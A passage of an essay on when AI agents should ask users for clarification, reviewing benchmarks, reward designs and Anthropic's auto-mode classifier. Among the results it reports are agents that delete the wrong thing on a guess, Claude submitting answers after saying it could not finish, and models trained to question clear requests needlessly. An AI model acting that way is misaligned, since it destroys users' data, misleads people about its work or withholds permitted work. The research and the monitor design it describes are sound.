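The gains varied more on two other benchmarks. In simulated office work, they were only 4 to 7 percentage points. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points, while Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question there, yet its score for partial progress rose by 7 points when the question tool was available. Users' answers can't explain that rise, so other differences of a few points may also be due to chance.

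*LHAW* also varied what Sonnet 4.5 was told about the user's availability. When the prompt described a supervisor sitting with the agent, waiting to help, Sonnet asked 266 questions and its partial-progress score rose by 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive, Sonnet asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 additional questions added only 8.9 points. With the executive, Sonnet evidently saved most of its questions for gaps that mattered, although that prompt also instructed it to make reasonable assumptions about minor details.

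### What makes a question useful

Some models in Ambig-SWE wasted questions. Llama 3.1 asked general ones, such as whether any workarounds existed, and learned little. DeepSeek-v2 asked about details of the code that the user often didn't know. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, such as an example of input that fails. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder averaged six, but they obtained about the same amount of information.

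A poor question about the staging databases would be "Could you give me more details about your staging setup and how you use it?" The user might write three paragraphs in reply without saying which database to delete.

A better question would be: "Do you mean `staging_2024` (which your team replaced last month), `staging_2023` (the first one created), or `staging_old`? None has a backup, so I can't undo the deletion. I can also leave all three." This lists the candidates and lets the user cancel the deletion, and the agent asks it before changing anything.

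When several details are missing, the agent has to decide whether to ask about them together. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) counted how many turns of conversation eleven coding agents needed to clarify programming problems with a scripted user. GPT5-Coder obtained 95% of the missing requirements in an average of 1.5 turns, often by putting several questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder obtained 64% in an average of 2.4 turns. It might ask about the type of data, wait for the answer, and only then ask about the sort order.

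Counting turns alone would flatter an agent that asks one question and gives up. Li and colleagues therefore also calculate a score in which a requirement obtained in turn t earns

1 ÷ log₂(t + 1)

A requirement counts for 1 if the agent obtains it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second, 0.5 in the third and 0 if the agent never obtains it. The score is the same whether the user takes ten seconds or two hours to reply, though the longer delay matters far more.

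*LHAW*, by contrast, seems to provide evidence against combining questions. A language model that judged the agents' questions found a fault of wording or form in 97% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked something. Across all the models, the most common such fault was putting several questions into one. The two results are compatible if the layout matters. A short numbered list saves a turn, but when a single sentence asks about a database, a backup and a deadline, it is easy to answer only part of it. Neither study compared the two layouts.

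Another limitation of ClarEval is that every problem in it is unclear and its prompt encourages agents to ask, so an agent loses little by asking too much. Li and colleagues' suggestion that the best models have largely solved detecting ambiguity therefore holds, at most, for agents already prompted to look for it. HiL-Bench, another benchmark, penalises both needless and missing questions.

### When to ask

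In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give an example much like the overnight sales report. An agent spends 30 steps building a table before it discovers that the user meant financial quarters. To measure the harm such delays do, they took 84 of the *LHAW* tasks, prevented the agent from asking questions, and supplied the missing detail at a fixed point in each run.

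The table shows the share of tool-use tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts, depending on when they received the detail.

| When the detail arrived | The goal was unclear | The data source was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
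| Never | 40% | 33% |

Some of these results come from very small groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the early drop for unclear goals is large. On coding tasks, supplying a missing rule 90% of the way through still raised success from 56% to 68%, so the abstract's claim that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none is too strong.

Gulati and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple bound:

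value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is how far the agent has already committed itself through steps that depend on the missing fact. With the sales report, C rises as soon as the agent starts collecting figures for one quarter. With the staging request, C stays at 0 while the agent reads logs, then jumps to 1 when it deletes a database. The agent should therefore ask about the quarter at once, but it can finish searching the server before asking about the database, provided the user will still be available.

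Agents don't yet time their questions this well. In a separate test of 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### What happens when people approve everything

None of these experiments penalized the agent for taking up the user's attention. The best evidence of that burden comes from a different kind of interruption, the permission prompt, which shows the user a command to approve or reject before the agent runs it. Claude Code used to show one by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

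Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the acceptance rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe.

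A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users, but that doesn't explain why they became less careful as they saw more prompts.

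An approval is informative only if the user would have refused something worse. If r is the share of commands that are dangerous, and users approve a share a of the dangerous ones and b of the safe ones, then

probability that an approved command is dangerous = ra ÷ (ra + (1 − r)b)

Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous and that users approve 97% of the safe ones. If they also approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, an approved command still has a 0.89% chance of being dangerous, barely lower than the 1% before review. After 50 prompts, that chance is 0.98%. A user who read carefully and stopped nine in ten dangerous commands would lower it to 0.1%.

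### What Anthropic built instead

Auto mode gives most of this checking to another language model, a classifier. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without review, but the classifier checks riskier actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. A fast first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check reasons about those cases.

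In Anthropic's tests, the two checks together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary use. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, a rule close to Saltzer and Schroeder's. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the user may have meant another job. By the same reasoning, it should block the deletion of `staging_2023` when the user has only said "the old staging database".

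Most of the misses that Anthropic examined also came from misjudging what the user had meant. The classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

In the study with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, though the testers were a weaker standard of comparison than an engineer protecting their own database. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption, made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

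### How a permission prompt differs from a question about meaning

A permission prompt for `DROP DATABASE staging_2023` shows the agent's choice but not the alternatives. A user who meant `staging_2024` has to notice the wrong year, and one who isn't reading closely will approve it with the same key they pressed for the previous 40 prompts. A question that lists three databases has no default answer, so the user has to pick a name, though they can still pick carelessly.

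Anthropic's figures suggest that people read some requests carefully. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code submitted for approval, compared with 3% of the permission prompts. A plan shows how the agent has understood the task, so it is closer than a permission prompt to a question about what the user meant. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command, which may explain part of the difference.

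Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users also let it run without approval more often. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems.

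When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time, to clarify a vague or incomplete request 13% of the time, and to get approval before acting 11% of the time. When users interrupted it, they did so to supply missing technical context or a correction 32% of the time. Claude might have avoided some of these interruptions by asking first, but the categories don't show how many.

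Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, so the figures measure how often it asks but not how often users were glad it did.

### Simulated users and real ones

The simulated users in the experiments on clarification reply at once, don't get annoyed and seldom give a wrong answer. In *LHAW*, the simulated user answers only questions about the missing details and tells the agent to use its judgment on everything else, so the agent rarely gets a confident wrong answer.

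*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how simulated users differ from real ones. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models played the user in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The models were more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. These differences could change how often the agent succeeded. Many of the models also rated the agent more favourably than people did.

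A user who says less at the start leaves the agent more to ask about, so questions could be more useful with real people than with simulated users. But real people may also ignore a question, misread it or tire of answering.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on shopping tasks. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

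The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user, which is about as large as the 8.2-point gain from Edwards and Schuster's separate detector. Scores from experiments with different simulated users are therefore hard to compare, even on the same tasks.

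## Measuring and training a threshold that depends on stakes

Most benchmarks score an agent by the tasks it completes, so guessing correctly earns as much credit as asking the user. Suppose an agent has to delete one of three staging databases, each equally likely to be the one the user meant. An agent that guesses completes a third of these tasks, and an agent that halts completes none. Many benchmarks, including *LHAW*, also count a task as solved if any one of three attempts succeeds. The guessing agent then scores 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%, although on a real server it would get only one attempt and would delete the wrong database two times out of three.

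Choosing or training models by scores that count only what the agent finished will tend to produce agents that guess confidently. A better score also has to count what the agent asked.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues published such a score in April 2026 in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* They took 300 tasks, half software changes and half database queries, and put three to five gaps into each. A needed fact is missing in 42% of the gaps, the request is ambiguous in 36%, and it contradicts itself in 22%. One query is for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races, with no definition of "quick". Another is for schools in northern California, but the schools listed in it are in the south.

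An agent finds most of these gaps only after it starts working. For example, it has to look through the racing database to learn that nothing there defines a quick stop. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and 11% when it had only the task description. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because they often appear in the description.

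The designers also made lucky guesses rare. They rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries, and kept a task only if models that couldn't ask questions solved it at most 5% of the time.

The agent asks questions through a tool. Another language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the missing fact if the question targets one of them, or "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. A question that covers two gaps gets at most one answer, so HiL-Bench doesn't reward the combined messages that saved turns in ClarEval.

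The main score, ASK-F1, combines two shares. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps it asked about:

ASK-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ASK-F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either one is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.08, which gives an ASK-F1 of 0.15.

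In the table, a task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved when the agent had to ask | Recall | Precision | ASK-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 0.19 |
| Database | GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 0.29 |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 0.53 |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 0.62 |
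| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 0.36 |
| Software | GPT-5.4 Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 0.38 |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 0.42 |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 0.28 |

The models could do the work but rarely obtained all the facts they needed. These companies have released stronger models since April, so the figures are better evidence of how difficult the problem is than of how well today's agents perform.

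Elfeki and colleagues describe ASK-F1 and task success as tightly coupled, and on the database tasks they do rise together. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest ASK-F1 but solved the most tasks. It asked 4.7 questions per task, against 2.7 for Gemini. Many were off target, which lowered its precision, but asking such questions doesn't make an agent fail tasks. The models solved so few of the software tasks that their order could be due to chance. Still, ASK-F1 measures how efficiently an agent asks, which is only part of what a user cares about.

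In the failed runs, the GPT models mostly acted on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing, whereas Claude sometimes wrote that it could not complete a task and then submitted an answer anyway.

### Cheap gaps and costly gaps

ASK-F1 has no term for stakes, so a missing file name counts as much as the missing name of a database to delete. This is defensible in HiL-Bench, where any gap left open makes the whole task fail and guesses almost never succeed, so asking is right whenever the agent can't find the answer itself. The benchmark can therefore test whether an agent notices a gap and asks a well-aimed question, but not whether it can tell which gaps are worth asking about.

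Instructions for ordinary work contain gaps of very different sizes. In an invented example, two agents each face 100 small gaps, where a wrong guess wastes 5 minutes, and 10 large gaps, where a wrong guess wastes 500. Asking a question takes 1 minute, and guesses are wrong half the time. Every question addresses a real gap, so both agents have a precision of 1.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
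| Cheap gaps asked about | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Costly gaps asked about | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| ASK-F1 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Minutes spent on questions | 82 | 30 |
| Average loss from guessing at cheap gaps | 50 | 200 |
| Average loss from guessing at costly gaps | 2,000 | 0 |
| Total | 2,132 | 230 |

Agent A has twice the ASK-F1 of Agent B, but its loss is nine times as large. Nearly all of that loss comes from eight high-stakes gaps in the instructions where it guessed instead of asking.

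A simple fix is to weight each gap by its loss when calculating recall. Agent A then covers 25% of the total loss and Agent B covers 93%. But a weighted score still rewards an agent for asking about gaps that aren't worth the interruption. If a wrong guess at a low-stakes gap lost only 1 minute, guessing would lose half a minute on average, while asking would take one minute. The best agent would ask about the ten high-stakes gaps and guess the rest, for a total of 60 minutes and an ASK-F1 of 0.17. An agent that asked about all 110 would get a perfect ASK-F1 but use 110 minutes. To identify the better agent, the benchmark has to compare the total minutes each one uses.

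### A test that changes only the stakes

UnderSpecBench varied the stakes only in the wording of the request. A better test of the halting threshold would vary L, the loss from a mistake, by changing the state of the server. In one version of the staging task, `staging_2023` has a backup that somebody restored last week to check that it works, and in the other it has no backup. The request, the three names and the logs are the same in both versions.

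The designer also has to control p, the probability that the agent's best reading is right. For example, the designer can give the agent a record of the user's earlier requests, in which "old" meant the least-used database nine times out of ten, and then have the simulated user mean that database in 90% of runs.

With p and L known, the test can assign the average loss, (1 − p)L, to an agent that acts, whether or not its guess was right in that run. Otherwise, a loss of 10,000 minutes that happens once in a thousand runs would decide the whole result by luck.

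The next table applies this to five simple agents. A question takes 1 minute, and each column is one version of the task.

| Agent | p = 0.9, L = 5 | p = 0.9, L = 500 | p = 0.999, L = 5 | p = 0.999, L = 500 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts | 0.5 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 51.0 |
| Always asks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Asks when unsure, whatever the stakes | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Asks when the stakes are high, however sure | 0.5 | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 2.5 |
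| Follows the threshold | 0.5 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

An agent that ignores the stakes and an agent that ignores its own confidence get the same total, so evaluators have to report the columns as well as the total. The agent that always asks also receives too small a penalty. One minute is reasonable for a single question, but users who face fifty stop reading them, so the test should include long sessions in which the penalty grows with each further question.

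Two additions would make the test harder to pass by habit. Some versions should make the user unreachable, so that halting is sometimes the best option. Others should contain a false alarm, such as a database with "production" in its name that holds only generated test data. An agent that has learned to stop whenever it sees that word would ask unnecessarily.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Training has the same weakness as measurement when it rewards only right answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess can only help, however unlikely it is to be right. Nine of the ten popular evaluations reviewed in the paper graded this way. A request for clarification also earns 0 under such grading.

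They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer that is right with probability p then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a target of 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at 0.9 it is 9.

The halting threshold has the same form. Compared with asking, acting correctly avoids c, the loss from asking a question, while acting wrongly adds a loss of L − c. With c = 1 and L = 10,000, as for the database without a backup, a mistake should count 9,999 times as much as a question saved, so the target is 0.9999.

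Kalai and colleagues considered penalties that match real harm but called them impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They settle for targets that may be arbitrary, as long as the instructions state them. Their objection is weaker for agents than for trivia questions, where the harm depends on what somebody does with the answer. An agent can tell from the command whether it is about to rename or delete a database, it can look up whether a backup exists, and a rough figure for L is usually enough. If the instructions state the target, the agent also doesn't have to work out the stakes itself, which users need it to be able to do.

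Developers can also accidentally teach a model to guess when they train it on its own successful conversations. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which may refer to the men's team or the women's. If the simulated user happened to mean the men's team, a model that assumed this without asking gets full marks, and training on that conversation makes it more likely to guess next time.

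To fix this, they first work out which sequence of actions, such as asking and then answering, does best on average over all the meanings of the question, then train only on conversations that follow it. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) had used the same correction to keep lucky guesses out of its training data.

### How CIGAsk rewards a question

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, distinguish the skill of knowing when to ask from the skill of asking something useful. CIGAsk, their method from September, rewards each skill separately. In the main experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions about financial tables, and 16% of the questions were ambiguous.

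1. The model receives a question such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" and a table with figures for 2018 and 2019.
2. It makes five separate attempts. In each, it can put up to three questions to a simulated user, who knows which year is meant, before it gives a final answer.
3. The final answer earns between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its words match the correct answer.
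4. Each question earns credit for what the user's reply added. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it, and the credit is 0.3 × log(probability with ÷ probability without). If the reply "2019" raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the credit is 0.33. A reply that adds nothing earns nothing, and one that misleads the frozen copy earns a small penalty.
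5. The whole attempt earns a bonus of 0.3 if the question was ambiguous and the model asked. It loses 0.3 if the question was ambiguous and the model didn't ask, and also if the question was clear and the model asked anyway. Answering a clear question directly earns no bonus.
6. Training then makes attempts that scored above the average of the five more likely, and the others less likely.

The copy in step 4 has to stay frozen because a model that scores its own questions changes the scoring standard as it learns. When the current model did the scoring, it asked for clarification on 23% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87% when the frozen copy did.

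The trained model's answers scored 0.80. The same model scored 0.58 after ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations, and that version never asked a question. Prompting the untrained model did worse. When the prompt let it choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. When the prompt made it ask every time, it scored 0.18, compared with 0.31 when it answered directly.

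Both rewards were necessary. Without the signed bonus, the model asked for clarification on only 17% of ambiguous questions. Its attempts at asking also failed about twice as often, for instance when it wrote a question and then made up the user's reply. Without the credit for useful replies, the model still asked for clarification on 76% of ambiguous questions but answered less accurately afterwards.

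The trained model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions, but also on about 26% of clear ones, which were far more common. Out of every 100 questions, it would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five of its requests for clarification were unnecessary. The same recipe did much better on a Gemma model, which asked about 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones. How often a model asks unnecessarily therefore seems to depend on which model the training starts from.

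The reward doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose the model thinks a question is ambiguous with probability a. Under the bonus alone, asking earns 0.3(2a − 1) on average and not asking earns −0.3a, so asking is better whenever a is above one third. The 0.3 cancels out, so a larger bonus wouldn't move this threshold. The other two rewards shift it in practice, but they don't depend on the stakes either. When Li, Wu and Meng tried bonuses of 0.1 and 0.5, the model asked about fewer ambiguous questions than it did with 0.3, though each setting had only one training run.

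### Models that ask too much

Penalizing a model for answering early is the easiest way to make it ask more, but this can also make it question people whose requests are clear. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built AskBench by removing details from exam questions or inserting false claims into them. In training, a model lost 2 points if it answered before the last turn and 0.8 if it asked about something irrelevant. It gained 0.8 for a question about some of the missing details and 1 for a question about all of them.

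On questions with missing details, the trained model's accuracy rose from 33% to 62%. But on a separate set of clear tasks, the share it answered without asking a question fell from 100% to 62.5%. For a related model trained to correct false claims, the share fell to 50%. The reported shares are all multiples of one eighth, so the set may have contained as few as eight tasks. The drops are still unsurprising, because every training question had something wrong with it and the reward never favoured answering immediately.

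Zhao, Fang and Cheng think a developer can tune this caution to the number of questions users will tolerate. They may be right, but tuning a general tendency to ask would make the model ask less about both databases and Valentine's cards.

Elfeki and colleagues also used HiL-Bench to train a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it received up to 1 more, depending on the share of gaps it had asked about. It received no reward for completing the task, yet it completed more tasks after training, and its precision and recall improved. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking questions in software tasks, and vice versa. This is encouraging, but with only 30 test tasks of each kind, it isn't strong evidence that asking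 is a general skill.

That reward also sets a fixed threshold for asking. In a task with four gaps, a question that hits a new one adds 0.3 plus 0.25 for coverage, and a miss subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above about 15%, whether the gap concerns a date format or a deletion.

Deng and colleagues trained a small model to watch another agent at work and ask the user questions on its behalf. They rewarded informative replies and avoided some over-asking by giving silence a reward of 0, so a question that only added distracting text could score lower than staying silent. Training cut the small model's questions from 4.2 per task to 1.3. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. When the researchers forced the small model to ask more often, success rose at first and then fell.

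The small model decides whether to ask after the agent has used a tool and seen the result. That works when a search has returned nothing useful, but on the staging server it would be too late if the tool had deleted a database.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tried to get the same selectivity by prompting alone. At each step, the agent scores how unclear the request is and how confident it is in its next action. If the first score reaches 0.5, the agent has to ask.

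In a set of simulated household tasks, half of the requests left out an object or a place. The F1 score for asking in the right tasks averaged 0.68 across five models, compared with 0.39 for agents that reported a single confidence score. The extra reporting seems to have distracted the agents a little, since their average success over all the benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. All of them also remained overconfident in their actions.

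The reported numbers weren't comparable across models. When Matsnev raised the boundary from 0.25 to 0.75, the share of incomplete household requests that GPT-5.1 caught fell from 62% to 4%, while DeepSeek-v3.2 caught over 90% throughout. A harness could in principle use a low boundary for deletions and a high one for renames without any retraining, but it would have to set both separately for each model.

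### Putting the stakes into the reward

None of these training methods makes the penalty for a wrong action depend on how much harm it would do. Berant and colleagues come closest, because they vary the penalty for asking a clarifying question. The model can answer one interpretation of the request, answer several at once, or ask. Each prompt states two penalties, one for asking and one for each word of the answer. The reward is the accuracy of the answer, up to 100 points, minus these penalties.

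After training, a Gemma 2 model asked questions in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking, 43% when the penalty was 2 points and 18% when it was 20. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties it had never seen. Without such training, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly asked more often as the penalty rose. The newer Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, with its rate falling from 34% to 22%, so some of this ability may come with better models.

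Individual decisions were less reliable than the averages. When raising the price from 0 to 20 changed the best action, the trained model made the right change in 45% of cases on one set of questions and 62% on the other.

Varying the penalty for asking a question affects the choice between asking and acting in the same way as varying the stakes, because that choice depends only on the ratio of c to L. If a right answer is worth 100 points, a penalty of 20 gives a threshold of 0.80 and a penalty of 2 gives 0.98. Deleting something without a backup has a threshold of 0.9999, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.01. The same training could therefore cover dangerous actions if somebody supplied the right penalty. The model in this experiment didn't have to work out the penalty itself, and it couldn't halt.

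A developer could instead penalize the agent for real consequences in a test environment, with a penalty of c for each question, d for halting and L for a wrong action. L would depend on what the agent could find out about backups and contents. But simply adding a large L to a method like CIGAsk would fail, because the method subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation.

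Suppose the agent deletes `staging_2023` in four of five attempts and asks in the other. The guess is right for 99 users in 100, and a wrong deletion loses 10,000.

| | Reward for deleting | Reward for asking | Deleting, after division | Asking, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 users in 100: the guess is right | 0 | −1 | +0.5 | −2 |
| 1 user in 100: the guess is wrong | −10,000 | −1 | −0.5 | +2 |

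The division shrinks a loss of 10,000 minutes to the same size as a loss of 1. Over 100 users, training would discourage asking 99 times and encourage it once, although deleting without asking loses 100 minutes on average and asking takes 1. Leaving out the division would preserve the relative sizes of the losses, but a single rare disaster would outweigh everything else the agent was learning.

Penalizing each deletion by the average loss avoids both problems. If every deletion in this task scores −100, asking scores higher for all 100 users. The designer has to know p to do this, as in the matched test above, so the same set of tasks could be used for training, with some held back for measurement. Berant and colleagues already average over the meanings of a question for a similar reason.

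### Training, a question tool or a hard limit

A team that can't wait for such training can instead change the harness or the system that carries out the agent's commands.

| | Training the model | A question tool in the harness | A hard limit in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the staging server | The agent learns to ask before it deletes | The agent can show the user three names and wait | The agent's account cannot delete databases |
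| What it changes | How often the agent misreads a request and acts | How little effort a question takes | How much a mistake can destroy |
| When it fails | The agent doesn't notice the doubt or the danger | The agent doesn't use the tool | The harm comes through an action that the limit permits |
| What it costs | Data, computing and perhaps needless questions | Interruptions | Correct actions that the system blocks |

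Many agents already have a tool for asking questions. Elfeki and colleagues note that Claude Code provides one and that Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. Their results show that a tool does little by itself, since every agent in the table could ask and none solved more than 38% of the tasks. A tool may still affect how often an agent asks, as Ji and colleagues suspect it does in OpenAI's harness. It is easy to add, and training an agent to ask is of little use if the harness can't deliver the question.

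A hard limit works even if the agent never notices a problem. Suppose training cuts the rate of wrong deletions from 2% to 0.5%. Without a backup, the average loss per request falls from 200 minutes to 50. A tested backup, stored where the agent can't reach it and restorable in an hour, cuts the loss to 1.2 minutes without any training. For irreversible actions, the limit should come before training.

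Permission limits are often less precise than a team would like. In PostgreSQL, for example, an ordinary account has to own a database to rename or delete it. A team that wants its agent to rename databases but never delete them has to give the agent an account that owns nothing, plus a small separate program that only renames databases.

Limits also don't help with most unclear instructions. Permission settings can't determine which quarter a sales report should cover, and a report on the wrong quarter breaks no rule. Only the agent can catch that mistake, so training and a question tool can help most in these cases.

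The two approaches also affect each other. A tested backup lowers the halting threshold for deletions, but an agent trained under a fixed reward will keep asking as often as before. The agent has to check for a backup and adjust its threshold to benefit fully from it.
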